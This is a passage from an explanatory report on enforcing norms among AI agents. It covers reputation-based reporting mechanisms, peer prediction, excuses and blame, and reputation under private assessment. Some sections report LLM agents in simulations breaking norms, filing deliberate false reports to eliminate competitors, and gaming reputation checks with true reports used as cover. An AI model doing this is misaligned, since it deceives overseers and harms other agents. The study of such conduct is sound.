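ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the value used in the main experiments, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. Two false reports lower a newcomer's reputation to 2/12, or 1/6.

### Mixing true reports with false ones

An agent can defeat RepVote by filing some true reports as cover. Suppose it files two true reports and then a false one. Its reputation is then (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 2/3, the same as a newcomer's. It can repeat this pattern forever, and each of its false reports will be enough to trigger a check. Checks on innocent agents cost money, and each one gives the checker another chance to make a mistake.

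The escalating penalty makes this much harder:

| False reports | Reputation with no true reports: RepVote | Reputation with no true reports: EscRepVote | True reports needed to return to 2/3: RepVote | True reports needed to return to 2/3: EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 20 | 330 |

Under RepVote, an agent could file 100 false reports out of 300 without ending up below 2/3. A fixed penalty of 3 per false report would reduce that limit to 42, and the escalating penalty reduces it to 9.

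Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, the reputation of any agent whose reports are false at a constant rate falls toward zero. This also applies to honest agents that make occasional mistakes. If the checker rejects 5 percent of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation is 0.84 after 20 reports but only 0.54 after 200. This decline matters little in a 15-round simulation, but a permanent platform would need to let old mistakes expire.

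A platform can also avoid relying on a single shared reputation for each member. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) warns that false reports can undermine a file-sharing system that gives everyone's opinion equal weight. It suggests that each member combine the shared rating with its own experience, giving that experience more weight for partners it deals with often. This protects members from lies about familiar partners but helps little when they judge strangers.

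### How the mechanisms performed

To score a mechanism, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that it had removed by each round. They plotted the first share against the second and divided the area under this curve by the area under the line for a mechanism that removes both groups equally fast, over the same range. A score of 1 is therefore no better than chance.

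Suppose a mechanism removes agents at a steady rate until it has removed 60 percent of violators and 20 percent of compliant agents. The area under its line is ½ × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. The area under the line for chance is ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the score is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. A mechanism that removed only 6 percent of violators and 2 percent of compliant agents would also score 3, because the score measures how well a mechanism distinguishes violators from compliant agents, not how many violators it removes.

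The table gives average scores over eight runs for each setting and type of bad actor:

| Setting and bad actors | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, badly trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
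| Chatbots, badly trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, badly trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
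| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five cases, one more than EscRepVote. In all five, the prompt had hinted at or demanded abuse of the reporting system. Backfire soon removes agents that constantly file false reports. But it also had the worst score in the table, 0.72, with badly trained chatbots. It removed compliant agents when they made mistakes or when the checker wrongly rejected their reports. EscRepVote gives less weight to an agent's later reports after a false one, but doesn't remove the agent for it.

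A platform that knew its bad actors would flood it with false reports could therefore do well with Backfire, but one that didn't know what to expect would be safer with EscRepVote. In eight cases, EscRepVote also used less of the checker's time than Checked did, though in another it used 71 percent more.

Small differences in the table mean little, because EscRepVote's score against badly trained marketing agents was 2.76 there but 3.40 in a separate test with the same settings and only four runs. The simulations also left out some likely attacks, such as manipulating the checker or returning under a new name after being removed.

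### When the judge is wrong

The study's main limitation is that it treats the verdicts of one language model, the cheaper of two judges, as the truth about who broke the norms. The more expensive judge agreed with those verdicts on only 81 to 89 percent of agents, and the cheaper judge missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the more expensive one found.

Ye and Steinhardt conclude that they probably underestimated how many agents broke the norms, because the judge missed some violations. The costlier judge found violations by 13 percent of the agents that the cheaper judge had cleared in the marketing setting, 28 percent in the chatbot setting and 37 percent in the fishing setting. Missed violations would also make them overestimate false reports, since a true report against a missed violator counts as false. The finding that some agents lied on purpose is better supported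 than the exact number of lies, because it also rests on reasoning in which agents said they wanted to eliminate competitors.

The judge could also read the agents' private reasoning, while other agents and the platform's checker saw only their actions. The judge may therefore have counted some violations that no witness could have recognised.

### Paying reporters when nobody can check

Every mechanism except Naive needs a checker that can usually tell whether a report is true. Sometimes there isn't one, for example when only a buyer knows whether the goods matched the description. For such cases, *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes peer prediction, which pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts what somebody else will report.

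Their numerical example concerns product ratings, but it also works for a norm requiring sellers to describe their goods honestly. Suppose half of sellers comply. A compliant seller satisfies 85 percent of buyers, and a dishonest one satisfies 45 percent. By Bayes' rule, if one of a seller's buyers is satisfied, the chance that another will be is 71 percent. If the first buyer is dissatisfied, the chance is 54 percent.

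Paying buyers just for agreeing with each other would fail. Even a dissatisfied buyer thinks another buyer is probably satisfied, so it would earn more by claiming to be satisfied too.

Peer prediction instead uses the first buyer's report to calculate the probability of each possible report by a second buyer. It then pays the first buyer the natural logarithm of the probability given to what the second buyer actually reports:

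| First buyer's report | Payment if the second reports "satisfied" | Payment if the second reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Dissatisfied" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 |

The payments are negative, but adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change which report is best. If the second buyer is honest, a dissatisfied buyer expects −0.69 from telling the truth and −0.75 from lying, while a satisfied buyer expects −0.60 and −0.66. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore an equilibrium. Buyers don't have to do the calculations, but they must trust that the platform has the probabilities right.

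The incentive to be honest here is small, only about 0.06 points. Miller and colleagues point out that a platform can overcome a conflict of interest by multiplying all the payments. But if a false complaint against a rival were worth $10 to the buyer, each point would have to be worth more than $150, and the payment for a single report could vary by about $140. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to disinterested witnesses than to competitors.

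### When reporters coordinate

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is always reporting "satisfied". If every buyer does the latter, each earns −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A buyer who reported "dissatisfied" instead would earn −0.62, so no buyer gains by switching. Because every report is "satisfied", the platform never learns of a violation.

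Agents can also profit by coordinating their accusations. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) describes payments of $1.54 for matching another client's report of good service and $2.62 for matching a report of bad service. An honest client expects to earn $1.34 after good service and $1.60 after bad service, in each case $1 more than from lying. But if all clients report bad service regardless of what happened, each earns $2.62.

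Miller and colleagues suggest several defences against collusion. If the reporters' payments come from one another, the total is fixed and they cannot all gain by colluding. The platform can also wait until all reports are in before choosing at random which reports to compare, and it can send suspicious cases to an outside expert.

Another approach is to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to adjust the payments to achieve this when there are two possible observations, one more common than the other, and the platform knows the probabilities. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that without that knowledge, for a large class of mechanisms, honesty can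 never pay strictly more than an agreement to swap the labels, so that everyone reports compliance as a violation and vice versa.

Reports can become useless even when witnesses don't collude. Witnesses often see how serious an act was but can only report "violation" or "no violation", so each must choose a threshold for how serious an act has to be before reporting it as a violation. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies platforms that pay such witnesses for agreeing with each other. If others report only very serious acts, a witness can match them more often by raising its own threshold. The others then have a reason to raise theirs too, until nobody reports any violations. Thresholds can also fall in the same way until everyone reports every act as a violation.

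Witnesses may also protect the accused. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) gives the example of a pizza company that sometimes deliberately delays deliveries to save money, and threatens to refuse future orders from clients who complain. In this example, the proposed mechanism guarantees that at least 90 percent of recorded reports are correct in any equilibrium. The guarantee is stronger when clients have more places to order from, because the threat then matters less.

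Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. According to Kong and colleagues, participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. However, the task took almost no effort, so the flat fee gave participants no reason to be careless. Participants also saw only the payments and weren't told that honesty was an equilibrium.

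### Occasional checks

Reporters can coordinate without communicating if they all see the same superficial clue. For example, students grading one another's essays could all grade by length, and their grades would agree even if nobody read the essays. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that when such clues exist, no mechanism based only on the agents' reports can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium. This result assumes that the probabilities aren't available to the mechanism in advance.

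Their solution is to have a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, check a random sample of the work. Students whose work is checked earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator, and the others receive a fixed reward. With enough checks, grading carefully and honestly is a student's best choice whatever other students do. They also prove that, for the peer-prediction methods considered, adding peer prediction would require more checks, because it brings back an incentive to coordinate that the checks must outweigh.

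The evaluator needs fewer checks when the reward for agreement is larger. Suppose that careful grading takes effort that a student values at 10 cents and raises the chance of agreeing with the evaluator from 50 to 90 percent. With a reward of $1 for agreement, careful grading earns the student an extra 40 cents on average when there is a check, so the evaluator must check more than a quarter of the work. With a reward of $5, checking just over 5 percent is enough.

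The evaluator can make some mistakes, as long as it doesn't rely on the same superficial clues as the students. For example, if a platform's checker judged advertisements by their tone, agents could earn the reward by reporting on tone too, without finding out whether the claims were true.

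## How should unintended and excusable violations be treated?

Confirming a report establishes that an agent broke a norm, but not why. One marketing agent may have invented a false claim about its product, while another repeated what its supplier had told it. An enforcer that ignores this difference will punish agents for violations they could not help, but if it accepts every explanation, agents will learn to prepare explanations in advance.

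### Four questions about one act

Judging such cases involves four separate questions: whether the act broke the norm, whether the agent caused it, whether the agent meant to break the norm, and whether it could have complied. The answers come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Broke the norm? | Caused it? | Meant to? | Could have complied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot uses the laboratory corridor during a test that nobody announced | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but it had no reason to avoid the corridor |
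| A car speeds because its speedometer reads too low | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but it had no reason to slow down |
| A taxi must take a patient to hospital without delay and must also obey the speed limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not with both norms |
| Robot r2, in the three-robot example, can move only into occupied offices | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If a caretaker had carried the delivery robot into the corridor, the answer to the second question would be "no" as well.

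People often deny that someone broke a rule when they don't blame that person for it. Turri and Blouw, in *Excuse Validation*, gave 153 US adults stories about people who blamelessly broke a rule. In one, Doreen drives at 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone because the speedometer of her newly serviced car wrongly reads 55. Across the stories, 92 percent of participants said that nobody should criticise the rule-breaker. Only half agreed that the act was in any sense incorrect, although all of them had just correctly stated the rule and what the person had done.

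The wording of the question greatly affected participants' answers. When Turri and Blouw asked whether the person broke the rules, 56 percent said yes. When they offered a choice between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91 percent chose the first. In another experiment, 41 percent of participants said that a ship's technician with a misprinted manual had not broken the rules, then said on the next screen that he had broken them unintentionally. Turri and Blouw think that people deny the violation because acknowledging it would sound like blaming the person.

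Witnesses on a platform may never report many blameless violations if they are asked only whether an agent broke a rule. Asking separately what the agent did and whether it was to blame should produce better records.

### Five kinds of excuse

Boella, Broersen and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks*, distinguish five kinds of excuse. The owner of the delivery robot might offer any of them:

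- **Lack of knowledge.** The robot never received notice of the test.
- **Lack of power.** Its wheels jammed while it was in the corridor, and the test began before it could leave.
- **Conflicting norms.** Another norm required it to clear the lift lobby for a stretcher, and the corridor was the only way out.
- **A different reading.** It put only its front wheels over the threshold, which the owner didn't think counted as entering.
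- **Common practice.** Every other delivery robot uses the corridor during tests.

Only the first two are clearly excuses. A conflict of norms is often closer to a justification, which, as *Excuses and exemptions* (2015) puts it, attacks the claim that the act was wrong. To offer a different reading of the norm is to deny that it was violated, though an honest misreading may also excuse a violation. Common practice suggests at most that nobody enforces the norm any more, or that a newcomer could have learned the wrong rule by watching others. It doesn't show that the robot had to use the corridor or that it was right to.

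Boella and colleagues judge an excuse by whether other agents continue to trust the agent that offers it. By that standard, excuses based on conflicting norms seem to work better than those based on a different interpretation of the norm. This is plausibly because an agent that broke one norm to keep another has shown that it takes norms seriously, while an agent that relied on a convenient interpretation may do so again.

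The philosopher Paulina Sliwa offers a single test for excuses. According to the University of Cambridge, she holds that a good excuse shows that the agent had a morally adequate intention but was prevented from acting on it. Doreen's excuse passes because she meant to keep to the limit, while that of a driver who speeds because everyone else does fails because the driver had no such intention.

The kind of excuse someone gives is little help in judging whether it is true. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* sorts the ways people explain away their own misconduct into four kinds: distorting the facts, negating the norm, blaming the circumstances, and hiding behind oneself. A false story about jammed wheels, for example, blames the circumstances and sounds just like a true one.

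### Measuring blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare what the agent did with what else it could have done, using the probabilities before it acted. Let φ be the bad outcome, a the agent's act and a′ an alternative. The difference that the choice made is

δ = max(0, probability of φ given a − probability of φ given a′)

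They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost more. If c(a) is the cost of an act, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N gives cost less weight. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest score among them. The cost term accounts for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but few people would blame him.

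Suppose that the delivery robot can use the corridor or take the longer route, which normally costs 10 units more in time and battery charge. The bad outcome is that the robot is in the corridor during a test. The longer route never leads to that outcome, and the corridor does so only if a test is running, so δ is the probability that a test is running. With N = 100, the robot's blameworthiness depends heavily on what it believed:

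| Situation | Probability of a test | Extra cost of longer route | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice, and tests run 2% of the time | 0.02 | 10 | 0.018 |
| The robot received a notice | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| The building sent a notice, but the robot's messages were off | 1 (0.02 by its own estimate) | 10 | 0.90 (0.018 by its own estimate) |
| The robot received a notice, but was carrying a defibrillator | 1 | 95 | 0.05 |

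In the third row, the robot's own belief would excuse the robot. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the enforcer to use instead the probability that the agent should have had. They give the example of a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning and prescribed the drug to a patient with a heart condition, who died from it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is to blame for the harm itself or only for the earlier failure to find out. Goodrich explains that if blame requires a bad motive, a well-meaning but ignorant agent is not to blame for the harmful act.

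The last row depends on choices that the formula makes explicit but doesn't settle. Somebody has to decide whether a delay for the patient counts as a cost of the longer route, and how much weight to give costs. With N = 1,000, the same robot would score 0.905.

An agent with no lawful option gets a score of zero. Every move open to r2 was certain to break the norm, so its choice made no difference. An enforcer should still check how the agent got into that position, because an agent could corner itself on purpose. In that case, applying the formula to the earlier move would show that the agent was to blame.

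The excuse "everyone does it" can also lower the score. Suppose 20 boats overfish a lake, and the stock has a 98 percent chance of collapsing even if one of them holds back. If that boat overfishes too, collapse is certain, so its δ is only 0.02, less than one-twentieth of the blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this result disconcerting. Treated as a single agent, the 20 boats would have a score close to 1, because together they could have saved the stock. How to divide that blame among the boats is an open question.

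### What an agent intended

An agent can be to blame for an outcome it didn't intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention is roughly whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome had been settled in advance. More exactly, the enforcer looks for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if they were guaranteed to turn out as they would after the agent's act, some alternative act would be at least as good for the agent. The agent was trying to affect those outcomes, and it intended the result it valued most among those it thought possible. A surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation is trying to affect whether the patient lives, and so intends a cure even if the patient dies.

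Suppose that entering the corridor ruins the laboratory's test. A delivery robot gets 20 units from delivering through the corridor and 10 from delivering by the longer route. It would still prefer the corridor if the test were already ruined, so it didn't intend to ruin the test. A saboteur robot gains 50 units from a ruined test and loses 5 by making the trip. If the test were already ruined, it would get 50 units by staying on its charger and only 45 by making the trip, so it made the trip to ruin the test.

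Whether a violation counts as intended can depend on how the enforcer models the case. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting one person stops it before it reaches five others. If the enforcer models the collision and the death as separate events, the agent intended only the collision. If the enforcer models them as one event, the agent intended the death. Two enforcers could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the agent intended the death.

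### Looking for intention in behavior

Applying these definitions requires knowing what the agent believed and valued, which an enforcer usually cannot see. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look for evidence in the agent's decision rule instead. They calculate the highest and lowest probability of the harmful event that any reasonable decision rule would produce, and see where the agent's own rule falls between them:

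intention quotient = (agent's probability − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The agent's scope of agency is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. If the gap is small, the agent could hardly have affected the result, so its choices are weak evidence of what it wanted.

In their simulated example, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The car's intention quotient was 0.73, close to the 0.75 the researchers required as evidence of intention. But its scope of agency was only 0.18, well below the required 0.5, so the result was inconclusive. They then tested the same decision rule in variations of the accident, changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. Across 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to 0.86 and the scope of agency to 0.52, enough to count as evidence that the car was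 trying to hit the pedestrian. A second car's quotient was 0.14, which is evidence that it was not. A third car's was 0.53, and the result was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

Enforcers can rerun an accident when the agent is software, an advantage they lack with people. But the method requires an accurate model of the world and access to the agent's decision rule, which a competitor may refuse to hand over. It also cannot observe beliefs, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues say it gives only incomplete evidence of intention. A car that drove recklessly to save time might score high on intention even if hitting someone was not its goal.

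Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning, which can provide another kind of evidence. Ye and Steinhardt instructed their judge to count a forbidden plan as a violation if the agent adopted it in its private reasoning, but not if the agent considered it and clearly rejected it. An enforcer without access to that reasoning has to rely on the reasons the agent gives afterwards.

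### Sorting violations by their reasons

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a procedure for handling those reasons. They separate unintended violations from disobedience, which is deliberate, and divide disobedience into four types:

- **Direct disobedience.** A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time. It hopes to avoid detection or thinks the gain is worth the fine.
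- **Justified exception.** The taxi speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency.
- **Civil disobedience.** Activists openly post images of breasts on a platform that bans them, because the ban also covers breastfeeding and cancer self-examination. They accept being banned and want the rule changed.
- **Trolling.** A rich owner has a car that always speeds, to show that fines don't matter to them.

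The taxi with the sick passenger would pass through the procedure as follows:

1. The institution opens a case. It records who acted, what happened and when, the context, the evidence, and any account or argument from the taxi.
2. It works out which norms applied and which of them the taxi broke. The limit was 50 kilometres per hour and the taxi was doing 80, so there was a breach.
3. If information is missing, such as the taxi's reason, the institution tries to obtain it and notes any change to the record.
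4. It checks the justification. At a minimum, the reason must be relevant to the breach, fit the taxi's account, and not conflict with reliable evidence. Suppose that hospital records confirm the emergency.
5. It checks whether its enforcement policy allows a waiver for medical emergencies. If so, it records the case as "breached, waived" and imposes no fine.

If the taxi fails step 4 or step 5, the institution checks the other types of violation in order. A violation with a valid excuse counts as unintended and usually brings a milder response. An open protest by an agent that accepts the sanction counts as civil disobedience. The institution sanctions the agent but also files the protest for whoever reviews the norms. An agent that boasts of its violation, gives no reason and wants the sanction is a troll, and the institution sanctions it without passing its case to the reviewers. Any other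 violation is direct disobedience, so the institution sanctions the agent and checks whether monitoring needs to improve.

The categories don't quite match the four questions. Slavkovik and colleagues mention duress as a recognised excuse, but an agent that breaks a norm because of a threat does so deliberately. Their procedure would wrongly label this violation unintended, because it puts every violation with a valid excuse in that category. The milder response may still be right in such cases.

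### Why record a breach that nobody punishes?

The taxi's breach stays on record because Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the enforcement policy. The norms determine what counts as a breach, and the policy determines what happens next. If the institution deleted a breach whenever it waived the fine, someone reading its records would think the taxi had kept to the limit.

An accurate record reveals patterns that no single case could show. Many waivers for the same norm may mean that the norm needs a written exception. If many agents plead ignorance, the institution may be announcing its norms badly. The record would also show if one taxi reported a medical emergency every Friday night.

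The victim may need the record too. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) point out that holding an agent to account can lead to remedies other than sanctions, such as correcting the error, compensating those it harmed, and changing procedures to prevent a repeat. A laboratory whose test is ruined loses the same amount whether or not the robot had an excuse. The building can waive the fine and still ask the robot's owner to pay for the test, or fix the system that failed to send the notice.

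### Should an enforcer consider fault at all?

An enforcer could avoid judging excuses by sanctioning every violation, regardless of fault. The effect on agents depends on how much care they can take and how often false excuses succeed.

Suppose a robot can check for notices before each trip. It breaks the corridor norm on 2 percent of trips if it checks, because some notices arrive late, and on 10 percent if it doesn't. The enforcer detects every violation and imposes a penalty of 20 units for each one it sanctions, and every violator claims to have checked.

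| Policy | Careless robot's average loss per trip | Careful robot's average loss per trip | Most that a robot would spend on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction every violation | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Sanction only careless robots, with no mistakes | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Accept all true excuses and half of false ones | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Accept half of true excuses and a fifth of false ones | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
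| Accept every excuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the enforcer can judge excuses perfectly, considering fault spares careful robots from sanctions and gives all robots more reason to be careful than sanctioning every violation does. If the enforcer accepts all true excuses but also some false ones, considering fault encourages more care only when fewer than 20 percent of false excuses succeed. That limit is the careful robot's violation rate divided by the careless robot's, so excuses are safest to allow where even careful agents often break the norm.

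Sanctioning every violation also removes the reason to invent excuses and the need to investigate them. But careful robots lose 0.4 units per trip to sanctions that they could not have avoided by checking, in addition to the harm from false sanctions. Some may respond by making fewer trips, which could be useful if the trips are dangerous, but not if a taxi starts refusing sick passengers. Research by March and Olsen, cited by Cranefield and Oren, suggests that people who expect to be held to account take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren don't expect the same of artificial agents designed to reason about accountability, unless the design copies human biases.

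A policy that sanctions only deliberate violations would miss harm that nobody planned. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) distinguishes agents designed to break the law from those whose unlawful behavior emerges as they interact, such as pricing programs that learn to collude without being told to. In the second case there may be no bad intention, but an owner may have failed to test or monitor the program. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that attributing responsibility to an artificial agent cannot replace the accountability of the people who created and deployed it.

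### Who has to prove the excuse?

False excuses are easy to produce, particularly for agents that write well. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tests language models with illicit instructions, including requests for misleading excuses such as a false claim of self-defence or of having misunderstood the law.

The minimum standard in Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure rejects only reasons that conflict with reliable evidence, so under partial observation a liar can pass by giving a reason nobody can contradict. A stricter standard would catch more liars but also fail honest agents who have no proof. Those agents end up in the residual category, direct disobedience, as does any agent whose reason the institution never finds out. The burden of proof therefore falls on the accused, even though a missing excuse doesn't show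 that the agent meant to break the norm. If sanctions increase with each offence, a wrong classification will count against the agent again later. A separate category for violations with unknown reasons would avoid this, even if the first fine stayed the same.

The burden of proof can decide a case. Suppose that half of the robots in the example check for notices and half don't. Out of every 12 violations, 2 come from careful robots and 10 from careless ones, so a violator has an 83 percent chance of being careless. If Blackstone's ratio sets the standard, the enforcer must be 91 percent sure of carelessness and can't sanction the robot. If the robot must instead show that it was more likely than not careful, the enforcer sanctions it. Suppose the robot then produces a log of its checks, and that 90 percent of careful robots could produce such a log but only 10 percent of careless ones could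 fake one. The chance that it was careful rises from 17 to 64 percent, which is enough to clear it under the second rule.

Canadian law divides the burden similarly. In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), a case about a city accused of water pollution, the Supreme Court of Canada adopted what Strantz's *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* describes as a middle ground between offences that require a guilty mind and offences where fault is irrelevant. The prosecution must prove the act beyond reasonable doubt, but the accused can avoid conviction by showing that it probably took reasonable care. As the Canadian judge Rick Libman explains in *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?*, the Supreme Court later found that this burden on the accused violated the presumption of innocence, but narrowly upheld it as a justified limit on that right.

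The case for putting the burden of proof on the accused is stronger when the accused can easily keep evidence. A robot can log every notice it checks with almost no effort, and Cranefield and Oren note that an agent that expects to give an account has to decide in advance what information to preserve. The case is weaker when the evidence would have to come from someone else, such as a building that kept no record of whether it sent the notice. It would then be fairer to make the building prove that it did.

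The enforcer should at least ask for the agent's side, whoever carries the burden. Isserow (2024) argues in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow* that people are bad at noticing the circumstances that excuse others, such as a looming deadline or trouble at home. An enforcer that relied on its own impressions would probably overlook many good excuses.

Slavkovik and colleagues did not test their procedure experimentally. They argue that, at this stage, a toy system would reveal no more about its weaknesses than conceptual analysis does. But an experiment could measure how many false excuses pass the check and how many honest agents fail it. These numbers largely determine whether considering fault is worthwhile. They also acknowledge that the procedure treats the institution as infallible, and they leave ways for agents to contest its decisions to future work.

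## What happens when agents disagree about whether a norm was broken?

Even a careful verdict may not convince the accused or the bystanders. In a group without an authority that everyone accepts, each member then acts on its own verdict. One member may punish an agent that another member considers innocent, and that other member may conclude that the punisher is the one breaking the norms.

### Three kinds of disagreement

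Suppose that the building's manager and the delivery robot's owner disagree about whether the robot broke the norm against entering the laboratory corridor during a test. They might disagree about any of these:

- **The evidence.** The manager thinks the robot used the corridor, while the owner thinks it took the longer route.
- **The meaning of the norm's words.** Both have watched the robot's front wheels cross the threshold, but only the manager calls that entering.
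- **The standard itself.** Both agree that the robot entered, but the owner thinks that urgent deliveries should take priority over the laboratory's tests.

They might also agree about all three and still dispute the robot's excuse.

A mediator can find out which kind of disagreement two sides have by first showing both the same complete record. If they now agree, they had only disagreed about the evidence. If they don't, the mediator can ask each to apply the other's definition of "enter". If each then reaches the other's verdict, they disagree about what the word means. If they still disagree about what the robot should have done, they disagree about the standard.

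### How small errors spread

Even agents that share a standard and a definition will sometimes disagree, because they make different mistakes. Two observers who each misjudge 5 percent of acts, independently of one another, disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

They therefore disagree about 9.5 percent of acts. Ten such observers are unanimous about only 60 percent of acts.

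These disagreements can make honest sanctions look like attacks. Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 acts are violations. An observer with a 5 percent error rate recognises 475 of them, but also mistakes 475 of the 9,500 compliant acts for violations. If it punishes all 950, a bystander with the same error rate will see no violation in about 24 of the acts that were violations and 451 of those that were not, so half of the sanctions will look unprovoked. If the bystander then punishes the observer, other agents may disagree about that sanction too.

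Game theorists study this problem in models of indirect reciprocity, where agents help those in good standing and sanction those in bad standing only by refusing to help them. In each round, one agent, the donor, can give up some of its own payoff to provide a larger benefit to another agent, the recipient. Other agents watch and update the donor's reputation.

A group that punishes cheats by refusing to help them needs a rule for judging refusals. Under a simple rule called scoring, helping is always good and refusing is always bad, so an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation. This discourages agents from punishing anyone. A rule called stern judging avoids this problem by counting it as good to help good agents or refuse bad ones, and as bad to help bad agents or refuse good ones.

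But stern judging makes each verdict depend on an earlier one. If Ann refuses to help Bob, observers will approve of her if they think Bob is bad and condemn her if they think he is good. Observers who disagree about Bob will therefore disagree about Ann, even though they all saw the same act and applied the same rule.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that everyone sees every act but misreads 5 percent of them, and that observers reassess every agent once per round. Two observers who agree about the recipient will agree about the donor unless exactly one of them misreads the act. Two who disagree about the recipient will disagree about the donor unless exactly one of them misreads it. If they agree about a share *a* of agents in one round, then in the next round they agree about

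0.905*a* + 0.095(1 − *a*)

| Rounds since full agreement | Agreement under scoring | Agreement under stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 83% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 67% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 56% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 51% |

After 20 rounds of stern judging, two observers agree barely more often than they would by chance. Under scoring, each new verdict depends only on the latest act, so old disagreements disappear.

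### Cooperation under private assessment

Under private assessment, each agent forms its own verdicts from its own evidence, with no public record. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested how well eight norms hold up under private assessment. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa had earlier singled out these norms, known as the "leading eight", because they sustain cooperation when everyone agrees about reputations.

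Hilbe and colleagues simulated groups of 50 players in which help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. Each bystander had a 90 percent chance of seeing each interaction and misread 5 percent of the interactions it saw. Players could follow the norm being tested, always help, or never help, and they tended to copy players who were doing better. The table shows how often players followed each norm in the long run.

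| Norm | Share of the time players followed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | It resisted both alternatives |
| An unnamed norm (L1) | 30.0% | Unconditional helpers replaced its followers, and cheats then replaced the helpers |
| Staying | 24.4% | The same cycle |
| Judging | 50.0% | Its followers considered everyone bad, so nobody helped |
| Simple standing and two unnamed norms (L3 to L5) | 0.5% or less | Cheats earned good reputations by refusing to help each other |
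| Stern judging | 0.0% | Reputations became random |

Even under consistent standing, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 percent. A group that follows this norm always recovers from a single disagreement, but recovery may be so slow that new errors arrive first. In some simulations, players who followed a slightly different version of the norm could also displace its followers.

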